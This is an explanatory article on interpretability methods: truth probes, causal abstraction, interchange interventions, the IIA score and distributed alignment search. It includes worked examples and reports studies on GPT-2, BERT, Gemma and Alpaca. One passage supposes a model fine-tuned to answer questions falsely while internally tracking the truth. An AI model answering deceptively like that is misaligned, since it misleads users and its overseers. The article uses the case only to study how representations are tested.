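# Causal abstraction, interchange interventions and amnesic probing as tests of a representation's functional role

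## What it means for a direction in a network to have a functional role

Causal abstraction, interchange interventions and amnesic probing are tools for finding out what a given part of a neural network's internal state does. All three involve changing that state while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. An interchange intervention replaces one internal value with the value it takes on a different input. Causal abstraction is a theory of when the results of such swaps justify describing the network by a small algorithm that a person can read. Amnesic probing removes a concept from the internal state and measures which abilities decline. Researchers use these tools because training a classifier to read a concept off the internal state, though easier, shows only that the information is present, and a network can contain information that has no effect on what it does.

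Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, and findings about the earlier model's internals may not hold for the later model.

### Directions, probes and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The arithmetic depends on the network's weights, which are learned in training and stay fixed while the network runs. In a language model, the input is text split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers, in which each token position has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its results to this list, and later layers take the sum as input.

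A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is a unit vector, an arrow of length one. An activation's value on the direction is its projection onto that vector, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A direction can combine many entries, so a concept spread over thousands of them can still be measured as one number.

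Researchers look for directions rather than more complicated arrangements partly because this has worked. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a variable that matters to its computation in a non-linear form. However, they cite small networks that do so, and concepts in large models that need more than one direction.

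A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a translation network. A researcher records the activations of its first hidden layer on many sentences, labels each sentence as English or French, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the error settles at a low value, the layer carries information about the language of the input. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum and a threshold, so for a yes-or-no concept it amounts to picking out a direction. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might work out something that the network's own later layers never could. (The reverse does not hold. If a simple probe fails, the information may still be there in a form it cannot read.)

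Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a narrower task, and it changes the weights. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes a standard case with BERT, an early transformer. BERT's developers first trained it on a large body of text to fill in masked words and to tell whether one sentence follows another. To fine-tune it for judging grammar, researchers add a linear classifier on top and train the model and classifier together on sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. The original model is the network before fine-tuning.

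Suppose a linear probe has found a direction in a language model's residual stream on which true statements get high values and false ones get low values. A company then fine-tunes the model to answer customers' questions. A researcher applies the old probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model, and it still separates true statements from false ones. Does the model still use that direction as it did before?

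The probe's success doesn't show whether or how the later layers now use the direction. They may read it just as before. They may have stopped reading it and use information from elsewhere instead, while the earlier layers still write it. They may now read it for another purpose, such as setting how confident the answer sounds, or read it with the sign reversed. Probe accuracy could be the same in all these cases because nothing after the probed layer can affect it.

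Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained truth probes on the language model LLaMA, using six sets of true and false statements. Yetman reports that the probes scored between 72.2% and 97.3% but did far worse on negated versions of the same statements, with some falling below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned to detect something that only correlates with truth in the original sentences. Even before any fine-tuning, then, the label "the truth direction" may overstate what such a direction represents.

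### Why causes and effects

Harding divides a network at one layer into an upstream system, which turns the input into an activation, and a downstream system, which turns the activation into an output. A direction's functional role likewise has an upstream part, which is whatever causes activations to take the values they do along that direction, and a downstream part, which is whatever those values cause.

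The idea that role matters to representation comes from the philosophy of mind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, urge machine-learning researchers to adopt that field's standard distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system, here a direction and the values on it. The content is what the vehicle is about, here the truth of a statement. A vehicle's content can't simply be whatever the vehicle correlates with. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, retell the objection, which Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light. If correlation determined content, the state would be about dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, and a person who took the horse for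 a dog would have made no mistake. The same problem arises for a truth direction if it also responds to false statements that sound plausible.

Some accounts of representation appeal to function. In Landau and Keren's summary, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to, and that this function comes from the system's evolution and development. Nicholas Shea says it can also come from learning from feedback, so his account can cover trained networks. On these views, what a state represents depends on both what produced it and what the rest of the system does with it.

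Ned Block defended a more general version in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986), which extended the functionalist view of mental states to meaning. On that view, a state is the state it is because of its role in the whole system. His encyclopedia entry *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) makes explicit that the role includes counterfactual effects, that is, what a thought would have led to if the stimulus or the person's other states had been different. An intervention can test these effects because it makes the counterfactual happen. Block also notes that some effects have nothing to do with meaning. Happy thoughts might strengthen the immune system without being about it. Likewise, a large enough push along almost any direction might garble a model's text, which would tell us little about what the direction represents.

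Saying that a state's role fixes its content is different from saying that its role is evidence of its content. If role fixes content, then a fine-tuned model whose truth direction has acquired a new role no longer has a truth direction, whatever a probe finds. Block separates the claim that role fixes content from a weaker one, on which having a role gives a state some content without settling which. A person can reject both of these claims and hold that content depends on history. The standard illustration is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that lightning creates by accident, with the right causal organization but no past. Experiments on activations cannot decide whether Swampman's thoughts are about anything, since they examine only the organization. But even on a historical view, a state whose function is to track truth should normally behave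 like one, so its causes and effects remain good evidence of its content. Geiger and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that role exhausts content, and the experiments can provide evidence without that claim.

Block calls roles "short-arm" when they end at the boundary of the system and "long-arm" when they reach into the world. Interventions on a language model measure only short-arm roles, from the text that goes in to the text that comes out. In principle, two networks could have the same short-arm roles while their directions were about different things in the world.

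For fine-tuning, the most serious objection to functional roles is holism. If a state's role includes all its causes and effects, then nearly any change to the weights gives every direction a slightly different role, and it is trivially true that a direction no longer does the same job. Block notes that a defender of roles can count only the causal links that matter, or require close similarity instead of identity. An experimenter has to choose one of these, and should say beforehand which effects count and how similar the roles must be.

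### Harding's three conditions and how to test them

Harding made this philosophy testable. She proposes three criteria for whether a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and says explicitly that they are not necessary and sufficient conditions.

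Probes test the information condition. Write *Z* for the property and *h* for the activation. The information that one carries about the other is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how badly its probabilities fit the labels, can never be lower than H(Z | h). So a low loss guarantees a minimum of information. With equal numbers of true and false statements, H(Z) is 1 bit; a probe whose expected loss is 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about truth. The guarantee covers only the kind of input that the researcher tested, which is how the negated statements could catch the LLaMA probes out.

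Showing that a network uses information requires an intervention. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use and usability* that decoding information shows only that the network could use it, and that a causal effect downstream is needed to show that it does. Harding's test removes information about the property and checks whether the output gets worse. Because nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, she uses probes as stand-ins for them. The edit must make every plausible, successful probe for the property less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. An edit that defeats only one probe might leave information that the later layers can still decode.

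The output must also get worse in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might assign 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the split should move toward 50–50. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the edit has changed the tense, but the model still gets the grammatical number right.

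A direction may have played a functional role even if removing it changes nothing. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike coincide, when either alone would have burned it down. Networks often have backups of this kind.

Replacing a value with a different one allows a more specific prediction than removing it. Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe to find that the model's activations record whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then added a vector to the residual stream that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Even within this model, the direction has this role in some positions but not others. The same work found that late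 in a game the model often arrives at its move before it has computed the board, most likely because by then almost any empty square is legal.

Replacing a value with a wrong one shows how misrepresentation would affect the output. Geiger and colleagues describe a task with two pairs of items, where the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm for this task computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the second pair is two matching smiling faces, and the experimenter sets the second value to "different". The algorithm then gives the wrong answer for these faces, the one that would be right if they were different. Causal abstraction defines what it takes for a network to implement such an algorithm.

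That establishes that a wrong value would mislead the rest of the system, but not that the network ever produces one without intervention. To test this, Harding runs the experiment in the other direction, on the network's real mistakes. Suppose BERT, fine-tuned on grammar, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations wrongly mark "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can edit the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, that supports the suspicion.

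### What changes if one follows Yetman

Yetman proposes four conditions and claims that they are jointly sufficient, but does not claim that they are necessary. The conditions are that the internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. "Robust" means that the behavior survives small changes in circumstances. The first condition is nearly the same as Harding's, and the others cover much of what her condition on use covers. Unlike Harding's conditions, Yetman's do not refer to a particular task or to misrepresentation.

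Yetman's conditions omit misrepresentation because representations do not produce success or failure on their own. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. A map that is right only about the highways works well for a driver who stays on them. Under Harding's conditions, the experimenter scores how well the network does its task and collects its errors to see whether correcting an activation repairs them. Yetman's require only that behavior change in a way that fits the supposed content, whether performance improves or worsens.

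Removing the reference to a particular task matters more here, because fine-tuning often changes the task. Yetman argues that a representation should help explain behavior across all the tasks to which the feature is relevant, as a map helps with any route through the city. An experimenter who agrees has to test the direction on many truth-related behaviors, such as answering questions, spotting errors and correcting a text. An experimenter who follows Harding can test a single task, but has to specify it and use the same one before and after fine-tuning.

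Suppose a model has been fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions falsely, and its earlier layers still encode truth along the original direction, but its later layers now use that direction to give the opposite answer. The model would score close to 0% on truthful answering. Removing the direction would force it to guess, raising its score to about 50%. Harding's condition on use fails on that task because the removal doesn't reduce performance. On false answering, the same removal would lower the score from near 100% to 50%, so the condition holds. By Yetman's conditions, the model represents truth and its behavior depends on that representation, whichever task is scored. Baker and colleagues add that a representation is not necessarily being misused when further training has given it a new purpose.

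All of these verdicts are defensible, but none quite answers the question of what the direction does. In this model, the direction's upstream role is intact and its downstream role is reversed. A direction can still represent truth without doing what it did before, so a comparison of the two networks has to test both roles.

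## Swapping internal values and comparing the network with an algorithm

Suppose a neural network adds three numbers and always gets the right answer. It might add the first two and then the third, start with the last two, or sum all three in one step. These methods all give the same outputs, so we can't tell from its outputs which one the network uses. The methods differ only when an intermediate result has a value that doesn't fit the input, and an interchange intervention puts such a value there.

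### One swap, step by step

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. The method that starts by adding the first two numbers is a causal model with three inputs, X, Y and Z, an intermediate variable S with the rule S = X + Y, and an output O with the rule O = S + Z. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and its weights determine the rules. The short algorithm is called the high-level model, and the network is called the low-level model.

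A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. If a researcher sets S to 9, S no longer depends on X and Y, and the output is 9 + Z. In these terms, an interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constant comes from another input. In an example from Stanford AI Lab, a researcher suspects that one hidden unit of the adding network holds S, and tests this as follows:

1. Choose a base input, (1, 3, 5), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).
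2. Run the algorithm on both. S is 4 on the base input and 9 on the source input.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input again with S set to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14, and this is the prediction.
4. Run the network on the source input and record the activation of the suspected unit.
5. Run the network on the base input, overwrite the unit with the recorded activation, and let the later layers finish.
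6. Compare the network's output with 14.

The correct answers for the two inputs are 9 and 15, so a network that outputs 14 is not repeating either one. The output would be 15 if the unit held the full sum, 11 if it held only the second number, and still 9 if the later layers ignored the unit. The swap tests what the network uses the unit for, because the output has to change to one particular value, whereas switching the unit off would show only that it matters.

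One swap is not enough to show what a unit holds, because an output of 12 would fit either a unit that held the first number or one that held the sum of the last two. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs.

### When an algorithm describes a network

To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping, which assigns the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. (Papers often call it an alignment.) Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the condition that the two must then meet:

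τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the algorithm), and i is an intervention on L. Run(L, i) is the full list of values that L's variables take under that intervention. The function τ (tau) translates such a list into values for H's variables, and the function ω (omega) translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H. On the left side, the researcher runs the network under the intervention and then translates the resulting values. On the right side, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm under it. Both sides must give the same values for every intervention that ω can translate.

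Constructive abstraction also restricts how the translation works. Each high-level variable X is assigned a set of low-level variables, Π_X, and these sets cannot overlap. A function π_X turns the values in that set into a value of X. These functions determine τ and ω. The mapping can leave out parts of the network and treat many different activations as the same high-level value. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the condition holds under a mapping of this kind.

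The researcher chooses which part of the network corresponds to each high-level variable and specifies how the network's inputs correspond to the algorithm's. These choices determine π for a hidden layer, so the researcher doesn't have to write it out by hand. π maps a part's activation on each input to the value that its high-level variable has on the same input. This fails if two inputs produce the same activation but the algorithm gives the variable different values, in which case the algorithm does not describe the network under that mapping.

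### The "same relation?" network, worked by hand

In the task with two pairs of items, the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues give a network for this task that is small enough to check by hand. The algorithm, written as a causal model, has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 if not. B2 is defined the same way for A3 and A4. C is 1, meaning "yes", if B1 equals B2.

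The network has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output. It uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

- First layer: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- Second layer: g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- Output: y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99 g3 − 0.99 g4)

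The sum h1 + h2 is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. If exactly one pair differs, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which counts as "no". If neither pair differs, the output is 0, which counts as "yes". If both differ, the last sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the answer is also "yes".

The mapping assigns B1 to the units h1 and h2 and gives B1 the value 1 when they are equal. It assigns B2 to h3 and h4 in the same way, and C to the output. No high-level variable corresponds to the second layer.

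An example interchange intervention copies the values of h1 and h2 from a run on the source input (1, 0, 0, 0) into a run on the base input (1, 1, 1, 0).

| Run | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| Source input | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | no |
| Base input with the source's h1 and h2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes |

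In the algorithm, the source's first pair differs, so the swap sets B1 to 0. The base input's second pair also differs, so B2 is 0. Because B1 and B2 are equal, the algorithm predicts "yes". The network also answers "yes" after the swap, although it answers "no" to both inputs without an intervention. Translating the network's swapped run into the algorithm's variables gives B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1, the same values as in the algorithm.

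Some swaps should leave the answer unchanged. With (1, 0, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, copying the first pair's units changes their activations from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both patterns mean "different", so the algorithm predicts that the answer stays "yes", and the network's answer does stay "yes". To play B1's role, the two units have to change the answer when B1 changes and leave it unchanged when B1 doesn't, however much their activations change.

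The 16 inputs give 256 ordered pairs of base and source. The network agrees with the algorithm on all 256 swaps of B1 and all 256 swaps of B2, and also when the experimenter swaps both variables at once from two different sources. With a slightly wrong mapping that assigns B1 to h1 alone, the network agrees on only 176 of the 256 swaps, or about 69%. Only the mapping has changed, and the network still answers every ordinary input correctly.

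The copied values should also come from real inputs. Suppose an experimenter sets h1 and h2 both to 5, a combination no input produces, while the second pair matches. The two units are equal, so by the rule for B1 the first pair matches and the answer should be "yes". But the network outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "no". The algorithm describes what the network does with values that its inputs can produce, and may not hold for others.

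### Interchange intervention accuracy

Large networks almost never pass every swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, therefore introduced a score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[κ(N(b, s)) = H(b, s)], summed over all pairs (b, s) in D

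D is the set of base and source pairs, and |D| is the number of pairs. N(b, s) is the network's output on the base input b when one part of the network has its activation from the source input s. H(b, s) is the algorithm's output on b when the corresponding variable has its value from s. The function κ (kappa) turns the network's raw output into an answer that the algorithm could give, for example by taking the most probable token. The bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

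The same paper illustrates the score with a tiny network that computes "and", so it should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2 and h2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.5 x2, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. The output is correct for all four input pairs. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in V1 and the second in V2 and then combines them. The mapping assigns V1 to h1 and V2 to h2.

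If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping V1 makes the algorithm combine a 1 from the source with a 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". The network's output matches the algorithm's on 26 of the 32 possible swaps (16 for each variable), so its IIA is 81.25%.

That score overstates how well the network matches the algorithm. The algorithm predicts "true" on eight of the 32 swaps, and all six failures are among those eight. In the other two, base and source are both (1, 1), so the swap changes nothing. The network therefore never answers "true" when the algorithm predicts it and the base and source differ. A device that always answered "false" would match the algorithm on 75% of the swaps.

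Geiger and Wu's group then trained the network on a failed swap, using the algorithm's answer as the target. A single update raised the network's IIA to 100% without changing its answers to the four inputs. A small change to the weights can therefore change whether an algorithm describes a network without changing the network's behavior, and comparing accuracy before and after fine-tuning would not detect this.

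IIA compares outputs, and experimenters often swap one variable at a time. When they do, an IIA of 100% on every possible pair of inputs shows that the network implements a simplified algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the one swapped. It doesn't show that several variables work together as the full algorithm requires.

Suppose a network computes the same yes-or-no value three times and outputs the majority. Swapping any one copy never changes the output, so an algorithm in which that copy has no effect would score 100% on these swaps. Swapping two copies together, using values from a source input with the opposite answer, would change the output and reveal the algorithm's error.

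Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Geiger and colleagues count 81 inputs in a version of the "same relation?" task with three shapes, which already gives 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. For a language model, researchers have to test only a sample of combinations.

### What an IIA of 80% leaves open

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation is mostly right or could be completely misleading if 70% of swaps succeed. The score alone isn't enough to tell, because different situations can produce the same score. A score of about 80%, for example, could mean that the algorithm holds for 90% of inputs and fails whenever either input in a pair is among the rest (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). It could also mean that the algorithm fails on a fifth of pairs with no pattern, or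 that most of the successes come from swaps that were unlikely to fail, as in the "and" network.

The part of the network might also hold a different variable from the one in the hypothesis. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found such a case by sorting inputs according to whether the abstraction holds for them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, to evaluate the logical formula "(o1 and o2) or o3", with each of the three parts true half the time. They then looked for a place in the network that held the final answer, and one in layer 7 had an IIA of about 0.78.

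To locate the failures, they built a graph with a point for each input that the model answered correctly. They connected two inputs if swapping worked in both directions, then searched for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were connected. In the main group, "o1 and o2" was almost always false. When it is false, the whole formula is true exactly when o3 is, so a place in the network that holds only o3 appears to hold the answer.

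If the place holds only o3, a swap goes wrong when o3 is false in the source and the two inputs disagree about "o1 and o2". That happens for 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 of pairs, which would put the IIA at about 81%, close to the observed 0.78. The place held only one of the values that determine the answer, but the inputs often made the others irrelevant, so the score of 0.78 didn't mean that the hypothesis was 78% right.

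In their second experiment, Li and colleagues found that their hypothesis held only for some inputs. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then a question such as "Who filled a cup?". They tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant statement in the list. They used whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at a site, in this case the last token in layer 15. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. An average over all ten positions would hide a difference between them. The hypothesis held well when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, but it mostly failed for the six in between, although the model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly.

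A network can also be partway between two steps of an algorithm. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly, and tested seven high-level models on each layer. Three of the models each stored a different input number, three each stored the sum of a different pair, and one stored the total. To test each model, they used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) that learns which directions to swap.

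Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, each partial sum fitted some of the time but not always, and the sum of the first two numbers fitted best. This may be because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second.

The model that stored the total scored 100% in every layer, because swapping the total just replaces the base input's answer with the source's. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, since it doesn't specify how the network gets from the numbers to the answer. An algorithm with less internal structure has fewer ways to be wrong, so a high IIA is weak evidence for an algorithm unless that algorithm could easily have failed.

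To measure this trade-off, they use different high-level models for different inputs. Their program starts with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often under one high-level model and adds more until the group's IIA reaches a chosen threshold. It repeats this with other models, then assigns the remaining inputs to the trivial model. The explanation's strength is the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial models.

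They tried this on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". One can evaluate the part in parentheses first and then apply the outer "not", or use De Morgan's laws to rewrite the formula as "X or not Y" and evaluate that. With the threshold at 100%, no single high-level model covered more than half of the 64 inputs in layer 10, while combinations covered 75% or 88%. With the threshold at 80%, every model and every combination from either method covered all of the inputs, so IIA could not be used to choose between them.

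Sorting inputs is risky because choosing them after seeing the results can make a bad hypothesis look good. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In the experiment with the ten statements, the groups were not an accident of the sample. The IIA was 90% on inputs picked by a classifier that used only the position, and 98% on inputs picked by one that used the model's internal features.

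A stable group supports a claim about a variable only if it contains inputs on which the variable takes different values. Li and colleagues also tried to isolate the language spoken in a given city within the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. Swapping the part they had found gave an IIA of only 14.3%. Sorting the inputs produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities replaces English with English, so a part of the network that had nothing to do with language would also pass the test. Li and colleagues conclude that the part separates a few large groups of cities and does not represent language in general.

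Equal scores before and after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that a representation plays the same role in both models. The original and fine-tuned models might both have an IIA of 80% but succeed on different input pairs, or the same location might hold the whole variable in one model and only one component of it in the other. An experimenter can check for such differences by comparing the two models' results on each input pair.

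### What every result is relative to

An IIA score depends on the high-level model, the mapping, the set of inputs and the output measure. Changing any of these can change the score even if the network stays the same.

Choosing a high-level model includes choosing which variable to swap. GPT-2 can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this task that first marks the repeated name as one to avoid and then copies the other name to the output. In their account, separate groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry out these two steps. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports swaps for both steps in the unmodified GPT-2, with an IIA of 0.995 for the output variable and 0.645 for the intermediate one. Testing only the output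 variable would make the algorithm seem almost perfect, even though that variable is so close to the answer that swapping it resembles swapping the total in the addition task.

Networks with identical behavior can need different mappings. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 independently trained networks, all with 100% accuracy on their task. The experimenters counted how many hidden units they had to swap together for the output to follow the source input at least 90% of the time, and the number varied between networks. In one network, it fell from four to three between two points in training because the best set of three units had crossed the 90% threshold, while task accuracy stayed at or near 100%. Such differences depend partly on the experimenter's choice of threshold. Deciding how much freedom to allow in choosing the mapping is harder, because without restrictions,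 some mapping will make almost any algorithm fit the network.

If an experimenter tests 200 independent pairs and 80% succeed, sampling error means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 85%. Even a perfect result covers only the kind of input tested. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces and who also knows up from down. If the child really uses the "same relation?" algorithm, it should also work for a pair of arrows. If it doesn't, whatever plays the role of B2 in the child's mind stands for something narrower than sameness, such as "same expression". Fine-tuning often changes which inputs a model usually gets, so an experimenter comparing a network before and after fine-tuning has to test both versions on the same inputs, preferably including both the old kind and the new.

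IIA usually depends only on the network's top answer. If the algorithm predicts "Paris" after a swap, the network passes whether it gives "Paris" a probability of 99% or 51%. A direction could therefore lose most of its influence in fine-tuning without changing the score. Measures that compare probabilities or logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities) detect such a loss, but the experimenter has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

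## Learning which direction to swap

An interchange intervention needs a mapping from variables to parts of the network. A person supplied this mapping in the examples worked by hand, but in a large trained network nobody knows in advance which part of an activation holds a variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds that part by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that also trains networks, and it can find variables spread over many units. But DAS usually looks for the part whose swap changes the output most, which can make a representation look more influential than it is.

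### Why single units rarely match a variable

The paper that introduced DAS, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describes another two-unit network that computes "and":

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. A researcher again proposes that h1 holds the first input and h2 the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm outputs "true" when the first input is swapped. In the network, h1 changes to 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false". Two of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way.

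The algorithm is right, but the mapping is wrong. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, and the four activations are the corners of a square tilted by that angle. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20°, the first coordinate equals x1, the second equals x2, and all 32 swaps succeed. Training does little to align such squares with individual units, because a later layer takes weighted sums of the units and can read a tilted direction as easily as a single unit.

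To swap the value on one direction, a researcher computes

h_new = h_b + d dᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and source inputs and d is the direction. The product dᵀ(h_s − h_b) is the difference between the two projections onto d. Adding that multiple of d gives the base activation the source's value on d and leaves everything perpendicular to d alone.

In the "and" network, the direction for the first input is d = (0.94, 0.34). The base input (0, 1) has activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 0) has activation (0.94, 0.34). The source activation minus the base activation is (1.28, −0.60), and its projection onto d is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 = 1.00. Adding 1.00 × d to the base activation gives (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). This is the network's activation on the input (1, 1), so it outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. Whole-state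 patching would have produced the source's answer, "false".

### How DAS finds the direction

DAS starts from a random rotation and improves it:

1. Choose a site, such as one layer at one token, and a number of coordinates to swap, *k*. Start with a random rotation matrix R.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input and record the activation at the site on each.
3. Multiply both activations by R.
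4. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the later layers finish.
6. Compute the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the answer that the algorithm predicts for the same swap.
7. Adjust R slightly to lower the loss, and repeat with other pairs.

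The network's weights stay frozen. If *k* is 1, the procedure amounts to learning the direction d in the formula above. To locate two variables at once, the researcher assigns the next *k* coordinates to the second variable and takes that variable's value from another source input.

The same paper tested DAS on a network trained on the "same relation?" task. DAS found a rotation in the first layer with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. No mapping to whole units scored above 73%. The experimenters then searched the part that held the first comparison for a smaller part that held the first object's identity. Swapping the best candidate succeeded about half the time, no better than chance, so the network seemed to store the comparison itself.

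BERT gave a different result when fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, with "taxi" in place of "car", for example. DAS again reached 100% IIA, this time for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. But the part of the representation it found could be split almost perfectly into one piece for each word's identity. It stored the two words rather than the relation between them, which later layers could still work out. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't always show how much of a computation the network has finished at a site.

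DAS requires the researcher to guess *k*, the number of coordinates to swap. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns *k* together with the rotation. A soft boundary separates the coordinates to swap from the rest and sharpens during training. They applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, which they asked whether a price lay between two bounds. Two algorithms that check the price against the bounds had an IIA at or above the model's own accuracy of 85%. Two others, one based on the midpoint of the bounds and one that treats the bounds as a single variable, peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation.

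Freezing the weights prevents DAS from training new computations into the network, but DAS still has a lot of freedom in choosing the rotation. For Alpaca, the rotation matrix alone has 16.8 million entries. In the original DAS experiments, DAS could even raise the IIA of an untrained random network if its hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its 16-number input.

### How DAS compares with other ways of choosing features

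Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark that measures, among other things, how well a method locates a given variable. They specify an algorithm and prepare pairs of inputs for each task, and each method selects a part of the activation to swap. The score is usually IIA, computed only on inputs that the model answers correctly.

In one task, the model answers multiple-choice science questions. The algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question's options are labeled A, B, C and D, and the source question's are labeled W, X, Y and Z, with the source's right answer in fourth place. The model should answer "D" if a swap changes only the position, and "Z" if it changes the answer letter. A method therefore has to separate two variables that often change together.

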